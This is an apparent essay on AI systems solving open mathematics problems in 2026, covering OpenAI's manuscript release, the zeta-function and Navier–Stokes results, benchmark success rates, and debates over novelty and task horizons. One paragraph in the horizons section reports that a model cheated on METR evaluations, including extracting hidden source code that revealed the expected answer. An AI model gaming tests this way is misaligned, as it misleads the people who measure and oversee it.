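Alpöge then gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable. With a generic prompt and no internet access, it solved five of them within 24 hours. One of the five was a theorem about quantum games that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had left open in 2016. Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on it a month before OpenAI's announcement, without much progress. A model other than Astra could therefore produce at least half of the August results, though Alpöge had the advantage of knowing which problems a model could solve.

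### The October release

On 6 October, a month after its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says each result used, on average, as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Nearly all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

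*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, as fully solved. For another 27 per cent, the model had settled special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not just searching for exceptions to general statements.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. By 10 October, fourteen others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but few people had read the manuscripts closely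 by then, and most of the results had no complete Lean proof.

The papers also rely on each other, so a mistake in one can invalidate several. For instance, one 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release. Its conclusion is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

The best-known result in number theory was a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI did not obtain by its standard procedure. The points where the zeta function equals zero, called its zeros, control how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from a simple formula's estimate. The full hypothesis puts all the important zeros on one line and limits the error to roughly x^(1/2). The October proof excluded zeros far from that line and gave a limit of roughly x^(7/8). When *x* is 10¹⁶, these limits are about 10⁸ and 10¹⁴. In Proofs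 and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". A proof of the full hypothesis followed 45 days later.

In computer science, the release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximation even slightly better than the one a standard method gives. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for most of her career, noted that the papers also directly prove the best possible hardness results for a class of such problems. This class includes dividing a network into four groups, a problem on which AlphaEvolve had made a small advance in 2025.

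Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. The day after the release, her husband, Aaronson (2026), wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. He also listed a way of multiplying whole numbers that beats a barrier dating from the 1960s. The old running time for numbers with *n* digits was proportional to n log n, and the new method raises the log n factor to a power of about 0.9999999999999. For numbers with a billion digits, this changes the formula's value by less than one part in a trillion. The improvement is of purely theoretical interest, and Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results he discussed.

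### Computer science and analysis in the autumn

The day before OpenAI's release, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how slow certain calculations must be. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Known methods took about n² steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. APSP is the problem of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places. Known methods took about n³ steps, and researchers had assumed that this exponent could not be lowered either.

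The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the exponent of 1.9992 reduces the step count by only about one per cent. But researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other algorithms could not be improved, and those arguments no longer hold. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

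Several results appeared within a week in late November. On 20 November Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found by guiding Claude through many attempts. Three days later Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP differ. Herbst writes in *167 Years, Then a Week* that OpenAI released its own proof within hours.

VP versus VNP is an algebraic relative of P versus NP. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of products, with plus or minus signs in the determinant and only plus signs in the permanent. There is one product for every way of picking one entry from each row and column, so a table with 20 rows has more than two quintillion. The minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant. The new theorem shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed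 to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, so no comparable shortcut using only these operations exists. In August Astra had proved only that a formula for the permanent of a table with *n* rows needs on the order of n⁴/log n operations.

OpenAI's two results of 24 November solved what Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. One result is an algorithm for linear programming, which looks for the best choice under limits such as a budget, with all costs and limits given by simple sums. Fast methods already existed, but their guaranteed limit on the number of arithmetic steps depended on how many digits the numbers had, whereas the limit for OpenAI's algorithm does not.

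The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that, on a flat-faced shape in many dimensions, any two corners are joined by a path along the edges whose number of steps is limited by a fixed power of the number of faces. OpenAI's disproof passed a check in Lean.

The invariant subspace problem in analysis concerns operators on a separable Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional counterpart of ordinary space. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on such a space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the one containing only zero, into itself, as a rotation of ordinary space does with its axis. A five-page paper signed by Claude, which Anthropic posted on 2 December, constructs an operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument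 and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

### Success rates

In their benchmark paper, Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint about the evidence on AI and research: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, was an attempt to fix this. From the 652 Erdős problems open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 that he considered significant and difficult. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean.

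A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, solved none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five in all, but the attempts cost more than $220,000. The 14 successful attempts accounted for at most $5,400 of that, so nearly all the money was spent on attempts that failed.

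The Lean requirement makes the benchmark harder than ordinary research. The unit distance proof takes 18 pages in prose, but a later formalization was 1.2 million lines long because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. The scores also date from 1 September, before the October release.

| Trial in 2026 | Problems tried | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
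| Gemini on Bloom's list, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| OpenAI's model on First Proof, February | 10 | At least 5 | 50% |
| DeepMind's agent on formalized Erdős problems, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Astra's ten results, August | About 500 (rumour) | 10 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, September | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | About 234 in full | 5.9% |

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) attributes the figure of 4,000 to OpenAI. Including the partial results raises the October rate to 9.3 per cent. First Proof's rate is far above those of the other trials, and it is the only trial in which every question was known to have a short proof. The difference fits the view that these systems find a short proof much more easily than they handle a problem that may not have one.

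The success rates do not form a clear trend, because the problems differed so much in difficulty. They help explain the large number of results in October, however. OpenAI's model fully solved 26 times as many problems as DeepMind's agent had in May, but it also tried about 11 times as many. Its success rate was only 2.3 times as high, though probably on harder problems.

When success rates are low, the date of the first famous result also depends partly on how many problems people try. If a model can solve one famous problem in a hundred, a team that tries ten has about a 10 per cent chance of solving at least one, and a team that tries 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. The unit distance result may therefore have taken ten months partly because nobody had yet tried enough problems.

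Epoch AI also maintains FrontierMath: Open Problems, a list of 50 unsolved problems whose answers a custom program can check. Shortly after OpenAI's August announcement, Understanding AI reported that AI had solved three of the 50, mostly less interesting ones.

On 12 August Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with solving another problem on the list, which was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A team of three people and Claude had found one. A day earlier Epoch AI had credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23, a finite group of symmetries, because the authors could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous. Its changelog records no further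 solutions up to late November, although results can also appear on individual problem pages.

Even this list changed. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported an AI solution to a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 but could not prove. Epoch AI later removed the problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. It removed others because the checking programs might have missed correct answers. Such removals can shift the success rate by several percentage points when only a handful of problems have been solved.

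### Still open in December

TechSpot counted five remaining Millennium Prize problems in October. The Riemann hypothesis has since been solved, which leaves four. Mathematicians disproved the sum–product conjecture for real numbers using techniques related to the unit distance proof, but the conjecture was still open for whole numbers when Quanta Magazine wrote about it.

Another example is the search for elliptic curves of high rank. These curves have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and the rank measures how plentiful their points with fractional coordinates are. In a 19 November entry, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* presented the race to find such curves as evidence of AI's current limits.

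P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture* (2026). Specialists disagree about how long it will stay open. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow sees no good approach and does not expect people or machines to find a proof in his lifetime.

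## First explanation: the systems lacked new ideas

Quanta Magazine pointed out that the gold-level scores of July 2025 did not necessarily mean AI would make important advances in research. The argument behind this doubt is that a problem experts have failed to solve needs an idea nobody has written down. The argument also holds that language models can only recombine old ideas, because they learn from what people have written. Recombining standard techniques is enough for olympiad gold, so a model could win gold and still be no use in research.

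Much of the evidence from 2025 fitted this argument. Neither Georgiev's team nor Gowers expected that year's systems to supply deep new ideas. Litt told Epoch AI in January 2026 that models had not really solved any problem that required creativity.

### Three grades of novelty

"New idea" can mean several things, and the argument is stronger for some of them than for others. The most modest kind is a new combination of published techniques for a particular purpose. A more ambitious kind is a new method that has no close precedent and ideally works on other problems too. The most ambitious kind is a new theory or question, which changes what mathematicians work on. One example is perfectoid spaces, a framework that Peter Scholze introduced in the early 2010s and that number theorists now use widely.

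The boundaries between these grades are blurred. Litt described a continuum between applying a well-known technique and developing a new one, and suggested that a new technique may just be a hundred things put together. He was unsure whether getting from one end to the other takes anything besides time.

The number of ways to combine existing methods is enormous. If mathematics had 10,000 techniques, there would be about 50 million ways to choose two of them and 167 billion ways to choose three. Nearly all of these combinations would be useless, and no mathematician knows more than a small part of the techniques. A system that has read most of the literature could find a great deal by recombination alone. The sceptical argument holds only if important open problems need more than recombination.

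### Claude and the zeros of the zeta function

In August 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. Sumner told it to try again, and after that contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going". Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work.

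Mathematicians had proved over several decades that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeta function's important zeros are on the line where all of them would lie if the Riemann hypothesis were true. Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 per cent, though it did not prove the hypothesis.

The results Claude used had already been published. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are spaced along the line, but they required assuming the Riemann hypothesis. More recently Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, made the techniques work without that assumption. Claude combined their results with a paper that Bombieri published in 2000.

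The combination uses a quadratic form, which is an expression such as x² + y² − z². This example is positive in two independent directions and negative in one. In Claude's proof, zeros on the line give directions in which a certain form is positive, and zeros off the line give directions in which it is negative. Claude then limited the number of directions with an inequality that uses two averages.

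A toy example shows how averages can do this. Suppose a form has strengths 3, 3, 3 and −1 in four independent directions. The strengths add up to 8 and their squares add up to 28. From these totals alone, we can conclude that the number of positive directions is at least 8²/28, or about 2.3, so there must be at least three. Number theorists can get such totals for the zeta function from the primes, without locating the zeros.

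Anthropic's mathematicians credit Claude mainly with the "courage" to treat the whole space at once, positive and negative directions together. The result clearly joins known methods, helped by a change of viewpoint, but experts did not regard it as routine. James Maynard of the University of Oxford, quoted in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and the result seemed to provide one.

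Maynard also said that, even on a very optimistic view, none of these approaches offered a path to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Showing that 100 per cent of the zeros lie on the line would not be enough, because infinitely many could still lie off it if their share of the total tends to zero. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof either.

A proof came in November, about three months later. This does not show that Maynard was wrong, since he was judging a set of methods, not predicting what AI would do next. But the limits of those methods revealed little about what the systems that had used them could do.

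### What was new in the zero-free strip

OpenAI's October proof about the zeta function excludes all zeros with a real part above 7/8. The important zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis (RH) puts them at exactly 1/2. Earlier proofs had excluded only a thin region along the strip's edge, which narrows further up. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who described it as a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

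One way to exclude zeros is to study the Möbius function μ. If the square of a prime divides *n*, then μ(n) is 0. Otherwise μ(n) is 1 when *n* has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number, so μ(6) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. Most of these values cancel when added up for all *n* up to *x*. If their sum never grows faster than about x^(7/8), the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8.

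*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes how the proof gets such a bound. The proof works in a larger number system that contains the square root of −3, and it places the Möbius sum in a large family of similar sums. Each has a label *u*, which determines how its terms are multiplied by sixth roots of 1. When *u* is the sixth power of a prime, nearly all the multipliers are 1, and the sum is almost a copy of the original. If the original sum were large, all these copies would be large too, and so would the family's average. A bound on the average therefore limits the original.

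To bound the average, the proof applies Poisson summation, a standard way to convert a sum into one over frequencies. This turns the Möbius values into cubic Gauss sums, the coefficients of a function known since the 1970s from work by Kubota and Patterson. A symmetry of that function replaces the sixth-root multipliers with simpler ones, for which number theorists already had a sharper estimate.

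Each of these tools already existed. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which he and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed. The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that such a result would. This weakens the sceptical argument in a way its supporters had not anticipated, because even if models could only recombine known ideas, that was enough to prove a result that many specialists had considered out of reach.

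Xie grades the overall design slightly higher, as a new combination that leans towards being entirely new, because a search found no earlier use of the Kubota–Patterson symmetry to bound Möbius sums. Later work supports treating the design as a method rather than a single lucky combination. Ji's *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (2026) applies the approach to a different number system, one containing the square root of −1. Its proof is shorter but excludes only zeros beyond 599/600.

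The approach also has a limit of its own. Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, shows that the argument excludes zeros beyond

B = 11/12 − ℓ/4

where ℓ describes the total size of certain prime factors that the proof builds into its average. OpenAI's choice of ℓ = 1/6 gives 7/8. A larger ℓ would exclude more zeros, but the error terms grow until the proof fails. After adjusting every parameter, Liu lowered the boundary from 0.875 to about 0.87496 and proved that this system of estimates can do no better. Stronger estimates might, but the full hypothesis would require 0.5.

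### The idea behind the unit distance disproof

Even the fine grids Erdős had in mind for the unit distance problem involve number theory. If the spacing of a large grid is 1/√65, a point in the middle has 16 others exactly one unit away, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². The count depends on how many ways a number can be written as a sum of two squares, which depends on its prime factors.

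With ordinary whole numbers, this count grows too slowly to disprove the conjecture. Algebraic number theory studies larger number systems, such as the numbers *a* + *b*√2, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. According to Quanta Magazine, the novelty of the disproof was that OpenAI's model found a way to use tools from this field.

This again combined known methods, but the model had to connect fields whose specialists seldom work on each other's problems and look for a counterexample to a statement that the experts believed. Sceptics had doubted that models could do either. The idea was also useful elsewhere, since mathematicians soon used related techniques against the sum–product conjecture.

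In another case, Quanta Magazine reports that AI found an object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. Mathematicians now think the paper is wrong. A system that only repeated what it had read would have repeated the paper's claim.

### Inventing methods

Xie looked for new devices in 38 of the 372 groups of papers in OpenAI's October release, choosing the most famous problems. For each group, an AI read the proof, picked out up to three devices and compared them with the literature. Each device received a grade of new, new combination, incremental or unclear. Xie gives no totals because many of the verdicts are mixed, but only one of the 38 results is rated simply incremental in the tables.

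The most common pattern Xie found is an established theorem used in an unfamiliar setting. For example, one proof about a famous infinite group depends on a 1983 theorem about maps with no approximate fixed points. Other proofs contain techniques for which Xie found no precedent, including the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in rational numbers.

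Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers. The usual plan for extending this result to fractions was to find a particular kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody had found one. OpenAI's proof does not use such a formula. The argument starts with a hypothetical machine that can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions. For any equation, two searches can then run side by side. The first tries whole numbers in turn as solutions. The second queries the machine about more and more equations in fractions, chosen so that one of the answers must eventually be no if the original equation has no whole-number solution. One of the searches always stops, so together they would settle whether the original equation has a whole-number solution. No algorithm can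 do that for every equation, so the machine cannot be an algorithm.

Another proof that Xie grades as new shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that any two points one unit apart have different colours. The proof shows that if such a colouring exists, however irregular, then a well-behaved one must exist too, and it then rules out the well-behaved kind. A natural way to prove the result would have been to find a finite set of points that cannot be coloured this way with five colours.

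At least one of these devices has already helped prove another result. An OpenAI paper on circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates arranged in layers, contains a lemma for proving that three-layer circuits need many gates. Xie reports using the lemma to prove a similar result for any fixed number of layers.

These grades are provisional, because "new" means only that the search found nothing similar, and for some papers nobody made a fresh search. The comparison also found several earlier works that the manuscripts should have cited. For one proof about charged particles, the published summary of the model's reasoning mentions a 2025 article six times, but the paper never mentions it. More thorough searches will probably show that some of the apparent inventions are combinations, but it would be surprising if all of them were.

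Some specialists who recognized their own work in the proofs were still impressed. In Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. One of his own is to replace a curved space with an object from ergodic theory. He found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he considers as far apart as they could be, and he called both solutions "deeply creative".

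Sauer's reaction makes it hard to use recombination as an argument against the systems. If skilled reuse of a few tricks counts as creativity in people, it should count in a model too. Aaronson goes further and writes of clever new ideas in all 372 groups of papers, a generous assessment of work that almost nobody had read at the time. He also predicted that mathematicians who understood the ideas could use them to do all sorts of new things, a prediction people can test.

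### Whether AI is mainly good at counterexamples

A more specific version of the sceptical argument is that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a system can do by trying many candidates, whereas a general proof needs insight. This was a reasonable impression in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed on 19 July. The Algorithmic Bridge also lists announcements from July that the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture were false.

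The larger samples since then do not support the idea that AI specializes in counterexamples. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 per cent. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) covers the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results on that list, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. The difference is too small to show that AI is worse at counterexamples than people are. The two samples of AI results probably overlap, because OpenAI's release included many famous problems.

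Finding a counterexample can also take more than trying candidates. The October results include counterexamples to two of Irving Kaplansky's conjectures in algebra. According to Xie, the constructions involve parameters as large as e^300000, a number with about 130,000 digits. No computer could search through objects of that size, so the proofs have to show by argument that a suitable object exists.

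The early impression may have come from how people heard about the results. A short counterexample, like the one to the Jacobian conjecture, is easy to post and quick to check, so it becomes famous sooner than a 200-page proof.

### Theories and new questions

The sceptics' case is strongest for the most ambitious kind of novelty. Xie found no new foundational theory comparable with perfectoid spaces in any of the 38 groups of papers. Nicholas Williams writes in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians have to work out what the good conjectures should be, as well as solve problems from the literature. In January, Litt said that mathematicians develop philosophies and analogies as they work, and that he had not seen models do this. But he immediately wondered whether this "mystical aspect" was anything more than a way of compressing many ideas into a form people can digest.

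Xie found no theory in the model's work, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. OpenAI gave the model a list of stated problems to prove or disprove and did not ask for a theory. Mathematicians can also take years to discover how useful a theory is, and Xie was writing within weeks of the release.

AI systems have shown some small signs of initiative in choosing questions. Sumner asked Claude only about the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude moved by itself to the related problem of the proportion of zeros. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that this was evidence of interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". But mathematicians had worked on that problem for decades, and choosing a good existing question is still some way from posing a new one.

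Calegari gives another reason to separate proofs from ideas. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), he borrows a comparison from Litt and likens the November proof to a book in the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that holds every possible book. In this comparison, Levent Alpöge found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf, and now everyone can try to read it. Calegari later agreed with a reader that his wording made the achievement sound too passive.

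The comparison works well for understanding, which comes only after someone reads the book, but less well for how the proof was found. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ texts of 1,000 characters, so nobody finds a proof by browsing. Something has to direct the search, and if a human mathematician did this, we would call much of it having ideas.

### What the explanation still covers

The explanation is wrong if it means that language models can never have new ideas. They have combined methods in ways that surprised the people who developed those methods, and they have probably invented some methods too. The explanation is more plausible for the systems of 2025, because their best results used familiar tools in short arguments, as in Ryu's answer to the question about Nesterov's method.

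Even for 2025, a lack of ideas is hard to separate from other weaknesses. In August 2026 Claude came up with 650 ideas in its first session, and all of them failed. The same model succeeded in the second session, when it spent far more effort developing and checking its ideas. Anthropic also thinks encouragement helped Claude get past an initial expectation that it could make no progress. Barreto and Price had similarly noticed that GPT-5.2 did better when they made open problems sound easier. Some of the earlier models' apparent lack of creativity may have been a tendency to give up too soon.

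The explanation may also have applied more to some fields than to others. Litt observed in January that models made real attempts at combinatorics problems, but in algebraic geometry they mostly looked for the answer in the literature and went one or two steps beyond it. By October this difference had narrowed. Bloch's conjecture is a central question in algebraic geometry, and OpenAI's release included a proof of it for a large class of surfaces. Xie rated the proof's strategy as new. Without success rates for each field, nobody can tell how much of the difference remains.

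The claim that the systems could not build theories is the part of this explanation that has held up best, but it explains little of the delay. OpenAI's model obtained the zero-free strip without a new theory, and there is no sign of one in the unit distance disproof either. If the systems still could not build theories when they solved these problems, that inability cannot have delayed the solutions. It could matter more for problems that nobody has yet stated.

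## Second explanation: research problems take too many steps

According to the second explanation, small errors build up along a chain of reasoning, so a system that can do work that takes a person hours fails at work that takes months. The system may have every idea a proof needs and still make a mistake while carrying it out. A task's horizon, the time a skilled person would need for it, is about an hour and a half for an olympiad problem and often months for a research problem.

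### How errors compound

Suppose a proof has *n* steps, a system gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step invalidates the proof. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct proof is pⁿ. At 99 per cent reliability per step, the system gets a 20-step proof right 82 per cent of the time and a 500-step proof right less than 1 per cent of the time.

| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step | Average attempts at 99% if the system catches every error |
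|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 20.2 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 101 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 505 |
| 5,000 | Practically 0 | 0.7% | 5,051 |

The last column assumes that the system detects each error at once and repeats the step. Each step then takes 1/0.99 attempts on average, so the total number of attempts grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Even a system that got half its steps wrong would finish 500 steps in about 1,000 attempts.

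Catching errors late takes many more steps. A system that can test only the finished proof would need about 152 complete attempts at the 500-step proof, or 76,000 steps. If the system notices nine errors out of ten, its chance of completing 500 steps correctly rises from 0.7 to 60 per cent.

People make mistakes too, and they finish long proofs because they reread and repair their work. Length therefore stops a system from finishing a proof only if the system cannot find its own errors, and whether it can find them depends on the feedback it gets.

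### Measured horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a way to measure horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts it will succeed half the time. A model that succeeds usually works much faster than a person.

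In March 2025 the best models had a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) counts about 230 tasks in METR's set, none over 30 hours.

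By June 2026 the measure had become almost unusable. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

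In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, though METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks.

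The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

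Results from real work are lower. In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Ratios in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply that the company's internal horizon at 80 per cent success was about 12 minutes.

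Compounding errors alone do not easily explain these figures. If every step had the same risk of error, a model's 50 per cent horizon would be 3.1 times its 80 per cent horizon, since ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 = 3.1. METR found a ratio of about 5 in its original tasks, and OpenAI's figures suggest 10 or more. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so models fail some short tasks and complete some long ones.

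METR's horizons do not cover mathematics, for which developers usually report scores instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers, but this reveals little about how long a proof the model can manage. As a rough guide, suppose that mathematical horizons started at an hour and a half in July 2025 and grew at the pace METR measured in software. By the Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, they would have reached 6 hours with a doubling time of seven months, or 17 hours with the four months that Newsroom America reports. Specialists had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for decades, so either mathematical horizons were much longer than these estimates or OpenAI found a way around the limits of a single agent.

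### The human work on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves under pressure, viscosity (internal friction) and outside forces. The prize question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which is called a blowup. The Euler equations leave out viscosity.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the modern search for a blowup to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder whose two halves spin in opposite directions. Computer-assisted proofs then became the dominant approach. Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different approach in his 2021 dissertation. He and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, worked without computers and looked for a blowup driven by an outside force.

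Their method stacks infinitely many layers of fluid motion. Each layer is a well-behaved solution, and together they form a cascade in which the speed becomes infinite. By 2023 the method worked for a version of the Euler equations, but it needed a rough force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

Infinitely many smooth pieces can easily add up to something rough. Each term of the sum

cos(x) + cos(2x)/2 + cos(4x)/4 + cos(8x)/8 + …

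is a smooth wave, but the total is so jagged that it has no definite slope anywhere. The later terms need to shrink much faster to make the sum smooth. In the fluid problem, the force has to stay smooth while the layers remain strong enough to cause a blowup.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up this approach in a private collaboration about a year before the announcements. They used several models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and progress was slow for most of that time. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and had verified it in Lean a week later. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read".

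Their work is good evidence for the second explanation. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already supplied the main strategy, so the difficulty was carrying it out. The people and the approach stayed much the same during the year, while the models improved. The year of preliminary results may also have helped, so the better models may not be the only cause of the August breakthrough.

### OpenAI's run

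OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the unfinished model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems.

The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could exchange messages. It assigned some groups versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes question, which require a proof that the motion always stays smooth, and others the opposite versions, C and D, which require a blowup and allow an outside force. A group that assumed the wrong answer therefore could not mislead the whole effort.

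One of the easier problems on the list was whether the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that the equations can. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. It also switched them to a further-trained version of the model during the run.

The groups explored different approaches at first. OpenAI later used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and passed them on in new prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents given these prompts found the solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti, speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

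The 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million per agent. If all of them had run from the start, they would have worked a combined 880,000 hours, about a century for a single agent. But the run lasted 88 hours, so no chain of reasoning could have been longer. OpenAI used many agents at once to explore more approaches and combine partial results, so the run is better evidence for the value of organized parallel work than for the horizon of any one agent.

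### The dispute over credit

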